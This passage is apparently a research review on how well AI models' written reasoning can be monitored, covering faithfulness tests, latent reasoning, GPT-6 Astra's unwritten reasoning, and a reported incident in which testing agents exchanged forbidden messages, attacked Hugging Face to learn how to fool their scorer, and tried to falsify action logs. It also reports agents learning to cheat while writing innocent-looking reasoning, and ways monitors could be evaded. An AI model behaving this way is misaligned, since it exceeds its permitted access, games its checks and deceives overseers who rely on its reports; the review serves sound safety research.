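Guan and colleagues later found that chance could distort the result. When a hint has no effect, the model still chooses the hinted answer slightly more often in about half of the comparisons. The monitor then looks bad for failing to find an influence that didn't exist. This had happened in a test of *sandbagging*, in which a model performs badly on purpose. Monitorability seemed to fall late in one training run, but by then the model had almost stopped sandbagging, and most of the remaining cases were noise.

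OpenAI now uses 18 of the 30 attempts of each kind to decide whether the effect is large enough to count (more than 1.96 times its standard error) and calculates the score from the other 12, so a lucky result in the first group can no longer raise the score. Under this rule, fewer than 10% of the sandbagging problems qualified after about step 600 of the training run, so OpenAI would report no score for that period. Readers of later reports of falling monitorability have reason to ask how often the behaviour still occurred.

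### Longer reasoning and the monitorability tax

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. Giving a monitor more time to think also helped more when it could read the chain of thought. The main exception was a test of whether models change their moral judgements to please the user, where monitorability was very low. OpenAI mostly tested its own models, but it also tested three from other developers that show their full reasoning.

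Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, which fits the necessity argument, since more text gives a reader more of the computation. OpenAI also found a way to get more text from a model that had reasoned only briefly, by asking it a follow-up question after it answered, such as whether it had used the hint. The model's new chain of thought often revealed more than the original one, and it helped more than the model's reply to the question. These results are preliminary, but a developer could limit the extra computation by using the method only on suspicious cases.

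Reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability at the scale OpenAI examined. In two large training runs, monitorability rose early and then stayed about the same. Two runs are limited evidence, and OpenAI warned that much more training might have a different effect. It has since reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors.

Model size also affects how easy reasoning is to monitor, because a larger model does more computation for each token and can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. To test this, OpenAI trained a series of models whose initial training differed in computing power by a factor of about a hundred, and gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often perform as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor.

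Suppose the 100-layer model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens and a 50-layer model needs 3,000. The larger model performs 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 layer computations, and the smaller one performs 50 × 3,000 = 150,000. If every layer takes the same amount of compute, the smaller model uses 50% more. But it gives an overseer three times as many tokens to read, with 50 layers of hidden computation between one token and the next instead of 100.

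OpenAI calls this sort of tradeoff a *monitorability tax*. A developer can either use more computing power or accept slightly worse performance. The experiment gives only a rough idea of the tax's size, because OpenAI trained each model once and a medium-sized one did not fit the trend. The problems were also similar to those used in training, and the comparison did not include the time users would spend waiting for the longer answers.

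### Explaining the Hugging Face attack

An incident in July 2026 gave investigators a reason to read chains of thought on a large scale. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, then spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why. The Redwood researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, also co-wrote the 2025 monitorability paper.

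For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared, and about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 said one reason was to get information about the automatic scoring system or access to it. This was the main motive for about 60, while only about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. Most of them hoped to learn how to fool the scorer.

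The reasoning also showed that agents often knew the attack went beyond their task. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Some agents raised ethical doubts, though these rarely changed what they did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had tried. A log of the attack could look the same whether the agents had misunderstood their instructions or chosen to ignore them. Clearer instructions might fix a misunderstanding but would do much less to stop agents that already knew the limits.

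The agents paid little attention to hiding their chains of thought, even while many were looking for ways to falsify the record of their actions. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read that record to see how they had reached their answers. At least 20% expressed clear interest in tampering with it, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. In those transcripts, the record of actions was partly false, and investigators could tell this from the reasoning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* agrees that the models were very open about such attempts in their reasoning, but maintains that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports are hard to reconcile on this point, though they may be describing different logs.

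METR doesn't know why the agents left their reasoning alone. One possible reason it gives is that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the agents had never learned to be careful about what they wrote there. If that is right, the investigation benefited from the kind of restraint that Korbak and colleagues recommend.

The numbers make the findings about motives look more certain than they are. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Some of the reasoning was also hard to follow, and METR marks passages whose meaning it could not establish. OpenAI allowed only thirty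 verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, which limits how far others can check the interpretation.

OpenAI used chains of thought to study how the models had learned to behave this way, reviewing millions of runs from training and testing. In training runs that contributed to the main model behind the attack, cheating and attempts to probe computer systems outside the task became more common over time. The rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed fairly steady, but serious cases increased sharply. Some of these actions had earned reward, which would have taught the model to repeat them.

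All this came after the damage. For days, the agents wrote down what they were doing, and the attack still went ahead. OpenAI has since said it is putting significantly more computing power into chain-of-thought monitoring so it can step in sooner.

### How developers could lose it

Korbak and colleagues describe four ways in which chains of thought could become less useful. Much more reinforcement learning could make the text drift from ordinary English, because a reward for correct answers doesn't require the reasoning to be understandable. Developers could train the chain of thought directly, to make it shorter or more polite, for example. Training the answer to look good may also affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both. Lastly, developers could adopt new designs that reason in activations instead of text, which Korbak and colleagues think is probably the most worrying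 possibility.

Baker and colleagues tested the effect of training the chain of thought directly. They told a less advanced agent not to change the tests for its programming tasks, but left it able to do so. It soon learned to cheat and said so openly in its reasoning. Late in training, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly every case. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so the agent received less when its reasoning looked suspicious.

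At first this worked. The agent became more capable and cheated no more than it had without the monitor. With further training, however, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while it went on cheating. The monitor flagged less and less, so a developer relying on it could not tell whether the agent had become honest or was hiding its cheating.

A milder version of the problem could arise when researchers use a monitor only to find and close loopholes. The loopholes the monitor misses stay open, and over many rounds the model might learn to exploit those more often. Baker and colleagues found no evidence of this, but they did not know how much pressure would make a chain of thought misleading.

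Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results when they release a model, and consider them when deciding how to train and use it. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version. A developer that chose a design without a readable chain of thought should at least explain the decision publicly.

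They think training a model's reasoning could be worthwhile if it made the model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor, so they don't ask developers to protect chains of thought in every case. They also take no position on whether users should see the reasoning. Users who saw it might report problems, but a company might then train the reasoning to avoid embarrassment. Baker and colleagues suggest showing users a summary written by another model, so that the original can stay as it is.

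Developers have made the most progress on testing and publication. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released most of OpenAI's evaluations and added results to the published reports on several older models. They also promised results for future models as long as monitoring remained an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. Others have begun to use the tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the Beam model with GLM-5.3-Flash, a similarly sized model whose full reasoning is available, and finds that they perform equally well on the process tests.

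Outsiders have a harder time telling whether these scores affect training and release decisions. Korbak and colleagues do not name a score below which a developer should stop relying on the chain of thought, and they say it is unclear what level would be enough. A monitor that works on a cooperative model may do much worse on one that is trying to avoid detection, so they suggest having a separate team try to defeat the monitor before anyone depends on it.

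## The case against resting safety on written reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring helps only if a model's text is related to how it acts and reading that text would protect people from the worst outcomes. Several research groups have found that models leave important influences out of their written reasoning, or perform well after training on reasoning that makes no sense. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks an agent built as Silver and Sutton propose would be dangerous even if people could read every word of its plans.

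### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Researchers usually test whether a chain of thought is faithful by planting a hint, as in OpenAI's intervention tests. If a model first answers B but switches to A when told that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, a faithful chain of thought should mention the professor.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models with six kinds of hint, some innocent, like a professor's opinion, and others improper, like a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time, so someone reading that reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence.

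Part of this gap may come from the test itself. In METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 science questions twice, with no hint either time. It got 52 wrong on the first attempt and 16 of those right on the second. If the second attempt had included a hint to the right answer, the model would have appeared to use the hint on those 16 questions without mentioning it. Anthropic's later work allows for random guessing among all the options, but not for a model that rules out two of them and guesses between the rest. Guessing doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because models still often failed to mention easy hints when METR switched to problems whose answers a model could not plausibly guess.

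*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also reason unfaithfully on ordinary questions, where researchers have planted nothing. One sign is a model answering yes to two contradictory questions, with a different argument for each. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test treats an incomplete explanation as a false one. A transformer does many things in parallel, and a short text has to leave most of them out. When they ran the test on three small open models, at least 80% of the chains of thought counted as unfaithful. They then replaced those texts with three dots. For one model, when the hint was the professor's opinion, 20% to 40% of the answers changed, so in those cases the model had relied on the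 text even though it never mentioned the professor. Zaman and Srivastava later report the same pattern in reasoning models.

They also gave the models more tries. One model mentioned the professor at least once in 16 tries about 90% of the time. If each try had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 tries would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89, but a monitor that read only one try would miss the hint 87% of the time. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra tries hardly helped when the hint was in the question's metadata.

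So the objection is right about what the test measures, but it is weaker as a point about oversight. A model may reason its way to A in text that affects its answer without the reader ever learning why it began to favour A. This matters when people treat the text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought also treat them as a way to interpret the model, including 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems.

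### Training on the wrong maze

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University doubts that a chain of thought has to mean anything to help a model. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They chose mazes because a program can check every step the model writes, which nobody can do with dozens of pages of English.

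The models learned from the working of A\*, a standard search method. A\* gives each square a score

f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal, counted in rows and columns as if there were no walls. It always explores the square with the lowest score next. If the start is in column 1, row 3 and the goal is in column 2, row 5, the starting square has g = 0 and h = 1 + 2 = 3, so its score is 3. Each training example gave the maze, a record of every square that A\* listed or explored, and the correct path. The models learned to write out both the record and the path for new mazes.

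With this training, a model solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same type, against 10% for a model trained only on mazes and answers. Its working was valid in 97.7% of the cases it solved. The researchers then trained another model on shuffled examples, in which each maze came with the working for a different maze. That model solved 83.3%, and none of its working was valid. Among models trained on more open, cave-like mazes, the one trained on shuffled working solved 89.1%, against 56.2% for the one trained on correct working.

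The content of the working can't have helped the shuffled models. But writing it gave them more forward passes, and they may have learned to use those passes to find the path in their activations. A row of dots didn't help Wei and colleagues' models, but those models hadn't been trained to use the dots. Consistency also seems to matter. As Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled a larger share of the examples, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share approached 100%.

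Reinforcement learning did not reliably restore the meaning of the written working. When the researchers continued training with a reward only for correct paths, the shuffled model's accuracy on its own type of maze rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, still without any valid working. The model that had learned from correct working on cave-like mazes also improved, from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with valid working fell from 81% to 43%. In the other model trained on correct working, that share stayed at about 97% to 98% on familiar mazes.

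*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), from the same group, concludes that people should not treat such text as thinking. The maze results show that useful text can be meaningless, but not that the text of current language models is meaningless. The checker also rejects a whole record for one illegal step. On the hardest mazes, whose A\* records ran to between 4,000 and 4,500 tokens, only 51.8% of correct answers came with valid working. If each operation takes five tokens, a record of 4,000 tokens has 800 operations, and a model that got 99.9% of them right would produce a flawless record only 0.999⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 45% of the time. A monitor could still learn a lot from a record with a few errors, though it could learn nothing about the maze from the shuffled records.

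### When the model needs the text

A model can use a professor's tip in one forward pass, but it would probably need to write out its reasoning to plan sabotage. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind build on this difference in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). A chain of thought can omit anything if it only justifies an answer the model has already reached, but if the model computes the answer in the text, it would fail without the written steps. When the researchers made the hidden behaviour hard enough to require written reasoning, the models exposed it. The models could learn to hide their intentions, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimization against the monitor.

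METR studied the same question in parallel, on different models. It gave them clues to hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using only problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. The 131 clues ranged from the plain answer to small puzzles. In one puzzle, a made-up email described a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and a second email said to add 4, making the answer to the mathematics problem 3 + 8 + 4 = 15.

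METR asked each model to decode the clues immediately, without writing out any reasoning. If the model gave the right answer no more than 1% of the time, METR counted the clue as requiring a chain of thought. Every model could immediately decode the three clues that METR had copied from Anthropic's tests.

METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that required written working and found only three in which a model might have both hidden the steps and failed to mention the clue. A second model, which saw the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of the runs that did not. When the clue was simple and the chain of thought often didn't mention it, the second model still identified about 99% of the runs that used a clue, probably because the chain of thought contained no real solution to a very hard problem.

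Specialists in manipulating models spent 119 hours trying to make the reasoning less revealing, but none of their prompts hid the model's use of clues from the detector. One prompt made the model talk like a caveman who gets his answers from trees and stars. The model wrote that it had counted 92 stars, right after working out that 56,892 divided by 100 leaves a remainder of 92. It gave a false source for the number, but the calculation was still visible in its reasoning.

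These results are strong, but the task was rather artificial. METR had to tell the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. It prompted the models to hide their reasoning rather than training them to, so it can't rule out that a trained model would hide its reasoning better. The runs with and without clues also came from different prompts, which may have made them easier to tell apart. METR also points out a more general problem, that researchers can check a monitor only when they already know what the model did, which is when they need a monitor least.

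METR accepts that a chain of thought may reveal little about simple misbehaviour. A model could flatter a user, mark down a job applicant for belonging to a protected group, or behave differently during a test without writing anything about it. Overseers can sometimes make misbehaviour harder, for example by questioning two copies of a model separately, so that the copies have to coordinate on the same lie. How much a monitor can learn also varies sharply between model families, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research.

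### Byrnes on rewards

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will be reinforcement-learning agents, closer to MuZero than to today's chatbots. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that their proposed method for giving these agents goals would fail.

In what Silver and Sutton call *bi-level optimization*, the agent maximizes its reward at the lower level while user feedback adjusts that reward at the upper level. Their description is brief, and Byrnes works from his own reading of it, in which the user has a "good" button and a "bad" button, and the upper level sets weights for 100 signals. In its simplest form the reward would be

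r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀₀s₁₀₀

where each s is a signal, such as a company's profits or the user's body mass index, and each w is its weight.

Suppose the reward for a fitness assistant counts steps and hours of sleep. A capable agent could attach the step tracker to a paint shaker and drug the user to sleep. If the user presses "bad", the upper level can give less weight to steps and more to heart rate, but then the agent could earn more reward by forcing the user to exercise. Byrnes thinks every combination of weights leads to a similar problem. Making the feedback itself the reward doesn't solve this, because the agent could then earn reward by forcing or manipulating the user into pressing "good".

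The agent's aims can also drift away from its reward. The agent has to choose a plan before receiving any reward for it, so it relies on a *value function*, a learned estimate of how good each outcome would be. Training corrects the estimate after the agent acts. The estimate may be badly wrong for an unfamiliar plan, and if the agent plans to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward, the correction comes too late. Byrnes compares this with people who refuse an addictive drug because they judge it by their present values, even though taking it would be rewarding. An agent might protect its present values from its developers in the same way.

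Developers usually deal with such problems by watching the agent, switching it off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for quite a while and to yield profitable products. The approach would stop working once an agent could foresee the intervention and plan around it, just as a person packs a lunch if they expect the cafeteria to be closed. Such an agent might behave well and hide its intentions while it gathered resources.

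Byrnes sees no reason to expect the agent to be kind anyway. Most people have innate social drives, and language models pick up much of their behaviour from human text, but this agent would have neither source. It would learn how queues work by watching people queue for ice cream, but that wouldn't make it want to wait its turn. Byrnes therefore thinks that if such an agent seemed nice, it would almost certainly be pretending, unless someone had found a reward that made it value kindness for its own sake. He believes such a reward probably exists, and he is looking for it.

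### Replies to Byrnes

Silver had already discussed the problem on a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes. He made the paper's point about agents responding to distress, but added that he did not claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained. Byrnes thinks Silver was aware of the problem but offered no part of a solution.

Sutton answered the post on X, and Byrnes responded there. In a talk that Byrnes also criticizes, Sutton asked whether fear of AIs that "don't even exist yet" comes from something about the AIs or from the people who are afraid. Byrnes replies that Silver and Sutton themselves predict what future agents will do by reasoning about their algorithms, so their critics can do the same. Sutton may also want a different outcome. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat reports that Sutton argued in 2023 that people may one day find it desirable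 and even necessary to grant advanced AI agents autonomy. That argument is about whether people should keep control, and it does not help show that the reward scheme would keep an agent safe.

One commenter on the post suggested that the problem might limit itself. An agent that writes convincing but wrong papers isn't much use, so developers may have to stop agents from gaming their rewards before the agents can become very powerful. Byrnes answered that a person could hold a reward button and press it only after checking that the agent had actually earned, for example, a billion dollars. The agent would then learn to produce real results and could make its owner a lot of money, until it became capable of seizing the button. The example is a good reason not to treat usefulness as a sign of safety. But it assumes agents that can learn from very rare rewards in open-ended settings, and Byrnes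 says nobody has yet invented the algorithms for that.

Byrnes's criticism of the scheme is hard to answer, because Silver and Sutton do not name a reward that would be safe from gaming by a sufficiently capable agent. His prediction that such an agent would almost certainly be callous is much more speculative, since it rests on reasoning and comparisons with people, and nobody has built one to test. He defends the prediction in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) against the objection that humans and language models both look like evidence against it. He told Shapira, in *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, that he works little on language models, so his argument is mainly about a kind of AI he expects to replace them.

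### What a readable plan would add

If Byrnes is right and the fitness assistant wrote its plans in English, a monitor might see the line about the paint shaker. The developer could then stop counting steps, but the agent would look for another way to score, and the developer still wouldn't know how to write a good reward. Byrnes also predicts that developers would respond to such warnings by adjusting the training until the signs disappeared, then mistakenly conclude that they had solved the problem. Baker and colleagues saw such signs disappear on a small scale when they penalized suspicious reasoning and their agent learned to cheat without writing about it.

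Even so, readable reasoning would help where Byrnes expects ordinary correction to fail. A deceptive agent escapes correction because its developers don't notice that anything is wrong. If the agent had to work out the deception in text, and nobody had trained it to disguise that text, the developers would have a chance to notice. They could then keep correcting it for longer, or decide to stop building agents of that kind. However, Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that a related approach, using AIs to help supervise AIs, is unlikely to help much with the next kind of system.

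His own research suggests another use for reading an agent's thoughts. He suspects that the human brain's reward system responds to what a person thinks as well as what they do. If that is how people come to care about one another, building an AI that cares about people in the same way might require a reward function that can detect particular thoughts in the AI's activations. Written reasoning would be a poor substitute for activations, because an agent rewarded for writing kind thoughts could learn to write them without having them.

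### Agents that learn from experience

Most of the evidence on faithfulness comes from models that first learned from human text, and METR's best results depend on clues that a model could decode only by writing out its reasoning. If an agent that learns from experience combined a language model with a world model, even a perfectly honest chain of thought could omit the world model's prediction that determined the agent's decision.

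Valmeekam and colleagues' maze solvers are closer to the agents that Ineffable Intelligence's investors describe. They never saw human language. Although they began by imitating A\*, in the last stage of training they earned reward only for correct paths. Some of them did very well while writing irrelevant text, so a developer who gave an experiential agent a written trace could not assume that the trace guided its actions. A basic check would be to alter the trace and see whether the agent acts differently.

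Byrnes's argument applies most directly to an agent trained without human data, because he attributes much of the good behaviour of language models to the human text they learned from. It is less decisive for Silver and Sutton's mixed design, where a language model might propose the actions. Byrnes would expect the influence of human text to weaken as reward shaped more of the agent's behaviour, and he thinks the small but growing amount of bad behaviour in today's reasoning models is already evidence of this. Even if people could read such an agent's plans, its developers would still need a reward that stayed safe once the agent was capable enough to game it.

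## How much reasoning can happen without being written down

METR could catch models using its clues because the clues were too hard to decode without writing out the reasoning. This kind of detection becomes less reliable as models learn to do more before they write anything. Developers can cause this deliberately by designing a network that passes results around internally instead of through text. It can also happen as a side effect when an ordinary network gets better at computing answers in a single pass. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, may be an example of both.

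### What a token leaves out

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits. The model uses a list of numbers at the top of the network to choose that token. If the list has 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, its raw capacity is 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits, about 7,400 times as much as the token can carry.

Both figures are upper limits. A token that the model gave a probability of one half carries only one bit, and much of any English sentence is more predictable than that. The list of numbers also holds far fewer usable bits than 131,072, because a network must behave in much the same way when its numbers change slightly and so can't treat every pattern of bits as a separate message. The token is a bottleneck only between the top layers and the bottom, because attention carries other results forward. The ratio of 7,400 is therefore a reason to try latent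 reasoning, but a poor guide to how much a model would gain.

### Coconut

Meta's Coconut, which Hao and colleagues described in December 2024, removes this bottleneck by feeding the top layer's list of numbers straight into the bottom layer as the next input. It does this a fixed number of times, then goes back to writing text.

A model trained on text has never seen inputs of this kind, so Hao and colleagues introduced them gradually. They began with problems whose solutions were written out in steps. Then they replaced the first written step with one or two latent steps and trained the model to produce the rest of the text. They repeated this with each later step until the model wrote only the answer. When they skipped this schedule, the model did about as well as one that answered immediately, so Coconut needed written reasoning in its training to learn to reason without words.

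Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with mixed results. On logic puzzles that require finding a path through a network of invented facts, Coconut scored 97.0% and used about 14 steps, while the same model with a written chain of thought scored 77.5% and used about 49 tokens. On school mathematics, Coconut scored 34.1%, compared with 42.9% with written reasoning and 16.5% with none. Hao and colleagues suggest that Coconut did well on the puzzles because a latent step can keep several possible paths open. This gives some support to Silver and Sutton's guess that a continuous medium would be better for thinking, but only for one kind of problem and in a very small model.

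Coconut is also slow to train. With ordinary text, every token is available from the start, so the network can process all positions at once. Each latent step, however, needs the output of the step before it, so a problem with six latent steps takes seven passes, one after another. That is manageable for GPT-2, but it would seriously slow training for a model that learns from trillions of tokens.

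### Huginn and repeated layers

Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues released in February 2025, still writes text but does more computation before each token. It has 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers. Two layers read the input, four form a block that the model runs repeatedly, and two turn the result into a token. In each round, the block receives its own previous output and the original input. The number of rounds varied during training and averaged 32, so a typical token went through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

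Huginn solved almost no school mathematics problems with one round and about 40% with 32, when it also wrote out its steps. On easier questions, it stopped improving after fewer rounds. Each round reuses the same four layers, so extra rounds add computation but no room for knowledge. Lu and colleagues later looked inside Huginn for the intermediate results a person would write down and found little evidence of them. They also found that extra rounds helped much less than a written chain of thought.

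Both systems are now mainly of historical interest. The repeated block has spread further than Coconut's latent steps, probably because it is easier to train. In October 2025, ByteDance researchers reported that looped models trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn, matched ordinary models several times their size. Those models were still small, and Astra would be the first leading model known to use the technique.

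Looping affects oversight because it increases a network's opaque serial depth. If the developer of the 100-layer network from earlier runs half of its layers a second time, each token passes through 100 + 50 = 150 layers. The opaque serial depth then rises from 100 to 150 layers, or from 8,300 to 12,450 in the finer units of Sheffield and colleagues' formula. With k extra rounds, the depth is 100 + 50k layers. The table shows the minimum number of passes that a plan of 5,000 sequential steps would then take.

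| Extra rounds through half the layers | Layers between one token and the next | Passes for 5,000 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 150 | 34 |
| 9 | 550 | 10 |
| 99 | 5,050 | 1 |

One extra round makes a modest difference, and the developer could get the same depth by building a 150-layer network. With ninety-nine extra rounds, the model could finish the plan before writing a word. The same code can run either number of rounds, so people who accept one extra round may still worry about the technique.

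Each round also adds computation to every token. With a budget of a million layer computations, the 100-layer network can write 10,000 tokens and the 150-layer version about 6,700. A developer who adds rounds has to give up some written reasoning or pay for more computation, so developers have some economic reason to avoid very deep loops. Nobody outside the companies knows what the best balance is, and it could change if someone finds a better way to train looped models.

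### Astra writes less

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using the evaluations that Guan and colleagues described. Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than Sol's at most lengths, and monitors that saw everything also did worse with Astra. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra, but that improvement is partly misleading. In one test, Astra was easier to catch because it hid a violation more clumsily than Sol, and OpenAI found no sign that it was less inclined to hide it.

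Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. More of its chains of thought were very short or empty, and these often left out the evidence a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, most of the gap closed. The gap remained in two tests, one about destructive actions and one where a patient's opinion may sway the model's medical answer. There the researchers' change to the task affected Astra's answers, but Astra gave reasons in its chain of thought that looked independent of the change, much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet often didn't mention the Stanford professor.

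Astra's wording could also affect monitoring. In programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, Astra tended to describe the cheat as a normal way of organizing code, while Sol tended to say more openly that it was getting around a rule. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment, and it attributes most of the gap in that test to the monitor's threshold for classifying reasoning as suspicious.

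A model may write a shorter chain of thought because the task is easy for it or because it has become more concise, so a shorter chain isn't necessarily a problem for oversight. The important thing for oversight is how much the model could do without writing anything.

### Half an hour of mathematics in one pass

Astra could still do far more than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text. This included tasks where it had to answer immediately with a number, so it couldn't move its working into the reply or a tool call. OpenAI does not currently plan to offer users this mode without written reasoning.

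The UK AI Security Institute measured how much models can reason without writing it down using a *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model gets right half the time. On competition mathematics without a chain of thought, it estimated 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, so Astra's time horizon was about 8.6 times as long. The institute cautioned that contamination may have inflated Astra's figure. If the problems or their solutions were in the training data, Astra could have remembered some answers instead of working them out.

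A second estimate covers more than mathematics. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested Astra on 37 sets of tasks from *Think Fast*, an earlier study by the same researchers. Astra scored much higher on some of them than GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model.

| Task, answered without a chain of thought | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Visual pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
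| Harder pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

The look-ups are especially relevant because each one needs the result of the one before. Astra followed chains of up to ten look-ups without an error. Better memory for facts would hardly explain this result, which suggests that the model can now take more steps in a row within a pass.

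These scores were hard to convert into a time horizon because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the task sets and the suite had too few long tasks to show where it would fail. A direct fit gave two and a half hours, which the researchers did not believe. When they added ten imaginary task sets, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. When they instead removed the task sets on which Astra's scores barely varied, they got 9.2 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5.

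The institute's 30.9 minutes falls within that range, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the second estimate depends heavily on imaginary tasks. A commenter on the post asked what justified them. Astra's prompt also differed from the one given to earlier models and helped to get immediate answers from it. On the 16 task sets that were neither too easy nor too noisy to give a usable horizon, Astra's median was only two or three minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall figure. That median is probably too low because it leaves out the tasks that Astra had mastered. The scores still show a large improvement, whichever horizon is used.

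Astra's estimated horizon is only about a minute and a half at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%, so a model that tried to work out a harmful plan without writing would often get it wrong if the plan took longer than that. Another commenter worried that a person can wonder how to escape, and which harmless-looking steps would help, in a few minutes of thought. A third replied that 15 to 60 minutes should not be enough for long-term planning or for evading good monitors, if companies are reasonably competent, but that the trend was extremely concerning.

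The researchers also added meaningless text to the prompt, a count from 1 up to some number. A count to 500 raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by 12.4 percentage points. The count gives the network more positions at which to work in parallel, but it doesn't let Astra take more steps in a row, because none of the numbers depends on Astra's own results. Opaque serial depth hardly reflects this kind of gain, so models could do more reasoning without writing it down even if their developer kept that depth constant.

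### Control over the text

A model that has to write out its reasoning could still choose what to write. OpenAI reported encouraging results on this in March 2026. Researchers gave 13 reasoning models instructions about their chains of thought, such as avoiding a certain word, and no current frontier model obeyed more than 15.4% of the time. Models often noticed that they had broken the rule and then broke it again. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had cut models' control over their chains of thought to less than a tenth of its earlier level. If that pattern had continued, more training would have made chains of thought more trustworthy.

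Astra departed from this pattern, following the instruction in 60.9% of chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI compares chains of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. In its own test, the UK institute measured 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, and found that control fell sharply over longer stretches of reasoning. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released the model. OpenAI was fairly confident that no significant part of the training had graded the chain of thought directly.

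Two of OpenAI's examples show the extent of this ability. When researchers told Astra to think about anything except the question, it filled its chain of thought with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk, then correctly named the official with a certain nickname. The answer required only a single fact, so Astra didn't need to write out its reasoning. When told to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem, it did so throughout, but a reader could still follow the calculation. Astra can change the style of its reasoning, or replace it when the answer doesn't depend on it, but neither example shows Astra hiding reasoning it needed.

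In a separate test, OpenAI asked models to secretly solve a mathematics problem while doing a programming job. It chose problems that normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw the full record detected the hidden work every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't conceal necessary reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. However, the monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant mathematics, and a real overseer wouldn't know what kind of hidden task to expect.

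Where the task needed little written reasoning, Astra did much better at evading monitors:

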